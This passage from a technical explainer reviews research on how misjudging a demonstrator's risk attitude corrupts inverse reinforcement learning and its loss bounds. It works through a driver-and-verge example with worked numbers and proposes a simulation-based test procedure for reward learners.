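Skalse and Abate leave risk-averse demonstrators to future work, but these conditions already exclude many of them. The driver fails both conditions, because the most likely action is to swerve, with an expected cost of 15, although staying in the lane has an expected cost of 4. The second condition also suggests checking whether risk aversion changes what the demonstrator usually does, because that is when it becomes a serious problem for the original task.

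These conditions only separate right rankings from wrong ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of an error with a distance called STARC. It removes differences that don't affect how policies compare, such as those from potential shaping, and scales the remaining rewards to a common size. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order.

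By this measure, no continuous demonstrator model guarantees a small error in the reward, however slightly the demonstrator's behaviour differs from the model's prediction. With two actions and β = 1, a person who prefers the first by 0.02 chooses it 50.5% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time, so a change of one percentage point in behaviour can make one look like the other.

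This is less alarming than it sounds, because neither person cares much about the choice. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on reward functions close to one under which all policies are equally good, and that such functions may be unlikely. Requiring every reward function to have the same overall size doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of shaping terms that don't affect behaviour.

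Another of their results is more relevant to risk aversion. If the learner's transition probabilities differ at all from the demonstrator's, the learner can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. The driver in the verge example behaves like a risk-neutral person who puts the chance of a collision at 50% instead of 10%, so treating this driver as risk-neutral has the same effect as giving the learner the wrong transition probabilities. The theorem is about the worst case, so a designer can't use it to estimate how often the error is large.

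Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, examining learned rewards, and considering other sources of data. They also suggest planning methods that allow for errors in the learned reward, though cautious planning didn't help in the verge example.

### Small errors and large ones

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They study a learner that picks the single reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. They first prove that in any problem with continuous actions, a demonstrator can differ from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and still cause a very large error in the reward. But the proof uses an artificial demonstrator, who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

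Their positive result excludes such demonstrators. It assumes that the probability of each action is a strongly log-concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

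where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. Improving the demonstrator model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues found support for this in experiments. They simulated people who underestimated randomness, were short-sighted or were still learning the task, and they collected demonstrations of a lunar landing game from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity. In these tests, a more accurate model of the demonstrator generally led to a more accurate inferred reward, and small errors in the model never caused disastrous errors in the reward.

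None of the tests varied attitudes to risk, and the positive result offers little reassurance about them because assuming the wrong attitude can be a large error. At the true cost of 15, the risk-neutral model predicts that the driver swerves with a probability of about one in 60,000, but the driver actually swerves 99.3% of the time. Skalse and Abate also criticize how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

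*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) comes closer to testing risk attitudes. The researchers simulated people with various biases in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. Pessimistic people overestimated the probability of bad outcomes, much as a person who averages the worst cases appears to. Loss-averse people gave extra weight to negative rewards, but at each step rather than over a whole run.

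When the learner assumed the standard softmax model, its posterior was sometimes worse than its prior, as in the verge example. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed the softmax model. With the right model, most biases, though not loss aversion, could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, because biased people sometimes acted differently under reward functions that would lead a rational person to act the same way.

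A learner that assumes the right type of risk aversion but the wrong strength may still draw wrong conclusions about safety. Suppose it understates the driver's aversion by assuming that the driver averages the worst 40% of outcomes instead of the worst 20%. Staying in the lane then scores 10, so the learner infers that the penalty for the verge is less than 10, and its bound on the loss is still 0, which is false. If it overstates the aversion by assuming the worst 10%, staying scores 40, so the swerve rules out nothing and the bound at the 95% quantile is a loose 16.5.

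A learner can also be wrong about the available options. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot believes that the person gave the worst possible feedback for the true reward, so it updates strongly towards the opposite reward. Suppose the learner thinks that the driver could have avoided the truck by braking, with a penalty of 1, when in fact the brakes were worn. It then infers that the penalty for the verge is less than 1, whatever risk attitude it assumes. The paper suggests that designers may be able to limit the damage by erring towards less harmful kinds of misspecification. For risk attitudes, the less harmful direction depends on the task, because a learner that assumes too little aversion underestimates the penalty for the verge but overestimates the penalty for a collision.

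### "The loss is bounded, so bad outcomes are too"

Even a correct bound may concern the wrong quantity. Suppose the learner knows the reward function perfectly and can choose between two policies. The first has a return of −10 on every run. The second has a 10% chance of a return of −95 and otherwise has a return of 0, so its mean is −9.5. Brown and Niekum define policy loss in terms of expected return, so the second policy has a loss of 0, and the bound is 0 at every quantile. But a person who judges policies by the average of the worst fifth of outcomes would score the second policy at −47.5 and the first at −10, a difference of 37.5 in favor of the first.

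A designer generally cannot solve this by building the person's risk aversion into a reward function that depends only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if two such reward functions rank all possible runs the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive factor. The standard risk-averse utilities are curved functions of the return, so no such reward function can turn returns into any of them.

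For example, suppose a task has two steps that can each succeed or fail, and the person values zero, one and two successes at 0, 1 and 1.5. A reward function that scores each step separately must give 1 for a success at either step, so two successes earn 2 instead of 1.5. To get 1.5, the second reward would have to depend on whether the first step succeeded.

One way around the theorem is available when different histories always lead to different states, because the reward can then depend on the history through the state. But designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that reward doesn't transfer to a new environment. Another way is to add the total reward so far to the state, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that the number of states can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. CVaR raises a further difficulty because it isn't the mean of any fixed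 function of the return.

A learned reward can fit the demonstrations well without capturing the person's attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate show that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward function. A learned reward can therefore reproduce a careful driver's route and still rank the other routes wrongly, and a loss bound depends on those rankings.

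The remedy is to measure loss by the person's own risk-averse objective. Brown and Niekum note that their framework accepts any loss that depends on a reward function and a policy. For each sampled reward function, the learner could compare the policy's average over its worst fifth of outcomes with the best achievable value, which gives 37.5 in the example. This takes more computation because the learner must find the best risk-averse policy for every sample.

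### A test procedure

Simulated demonstrators are the best starting point. Chan and colleagues explain that experimenters can't choose a real person's biases and have no independent way of knowing the person's true reward function. The task should have both an ambiguous reward and more outcome risk than TrashBot had.

The designer draws many reward functions from the prior, simulates demonstrators with each attitude to risk, and gives their behaviour to learners that assume each attitude. The designer should run every combination with and without caution about the reward. The table shows this test for drivers who swerve onto the verge, with a learner that averages the worst fifth of hypotheses. The bound, at the 95% quantile, is for using the verge when the detour is available.

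| Driver's attitude | Assumed attitude | Bound | Share of drivers for whom it holds | Learner's choice | Average cost | Average cost for the worst fifth of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 0 | 100% | verge | 2 | 3.6 |
| neutral | averse | 7 | 100% | detour | 12 | 12 |
| averse | neutral | 0 | 60% | verge | 10 | 18 |
| averse | averse | 7 | 95% | detour | 12 | 12 |

In the third row, the bound holds for only 60% of drivers instead of 95%. The average cost is lower than in the fourth row, so the error is visible only in the bound's success rate and in the cost for the worst fifth of drivers.

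For comparison, the learner should also run without caution. It then takes the verge in all four rows, because the verge's estimated cost is 2 or 10 and the detour costs 12. The third row is the same with and without caution, so caution had no effect there.

**One test is to remove one kind of uncertainty at a time.** If staying in the lane always costs 4, instead of costing 40 with 10% probability, the learner infers under both demonstrator models that the verge costs less than 4. Lazzati and Metelli's result for environments without randomness implies the same for curved utilities, as long as the demonstrator always acts optimally. If the posteriors still differ, the program has an error or the risk setting also changes something else. For example, squaring costs in a softmax model changes how noisy the choices are, because the difference between costs of 3 and 4 grows from 1 to 7.

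The designer then makes outcomes random again and tells the learner the true reward. Uncertainty about the reward should no longer make the learner cautious, so any remaining caution is about outcomes. With real people, the designer can remove chance by asking them to choose between guaranteed outcomes, such as the verge and the detour, and then compare their answers with the learner's predictions.

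**Varying the amount of data.** The designer repeats the tests with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, and checks both whether the posterior narrows and whether the estimates approach the true reward. Some demonstrations should come from environments with different probabilities and stakes.

**Tests of the bounds should include timid policies.** A bound at the 95% quantile should hold for at least about 95% of simulated demonstrators. In the detour example, suppose a stuck driver can either wait 130 minutes for help or hit a post, which would do the same damage as a collision. The risk-neutral model infers that a collision is worse than a 150-minute delay, so its bound on the loss from waiting is 0. With the uniform prior up to 200 minutes, that bound holds for only 41% of the risk-averse drivers who took the 15-minute detour.

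The simulated demonstrators should also include risk attitudes missing from the learner's list. Drivers who square their costs swerve onto the verge whenever it costs less than about 12.6. For these drivers, the risk-neutral model's bound of 0 holds 95% of the time, because few of them have a cost above 12. A designer who tested only neutral drivers and drivers who square costs would approve a bound that fails for 40% of drivers who average the worst fifth of outcomes.
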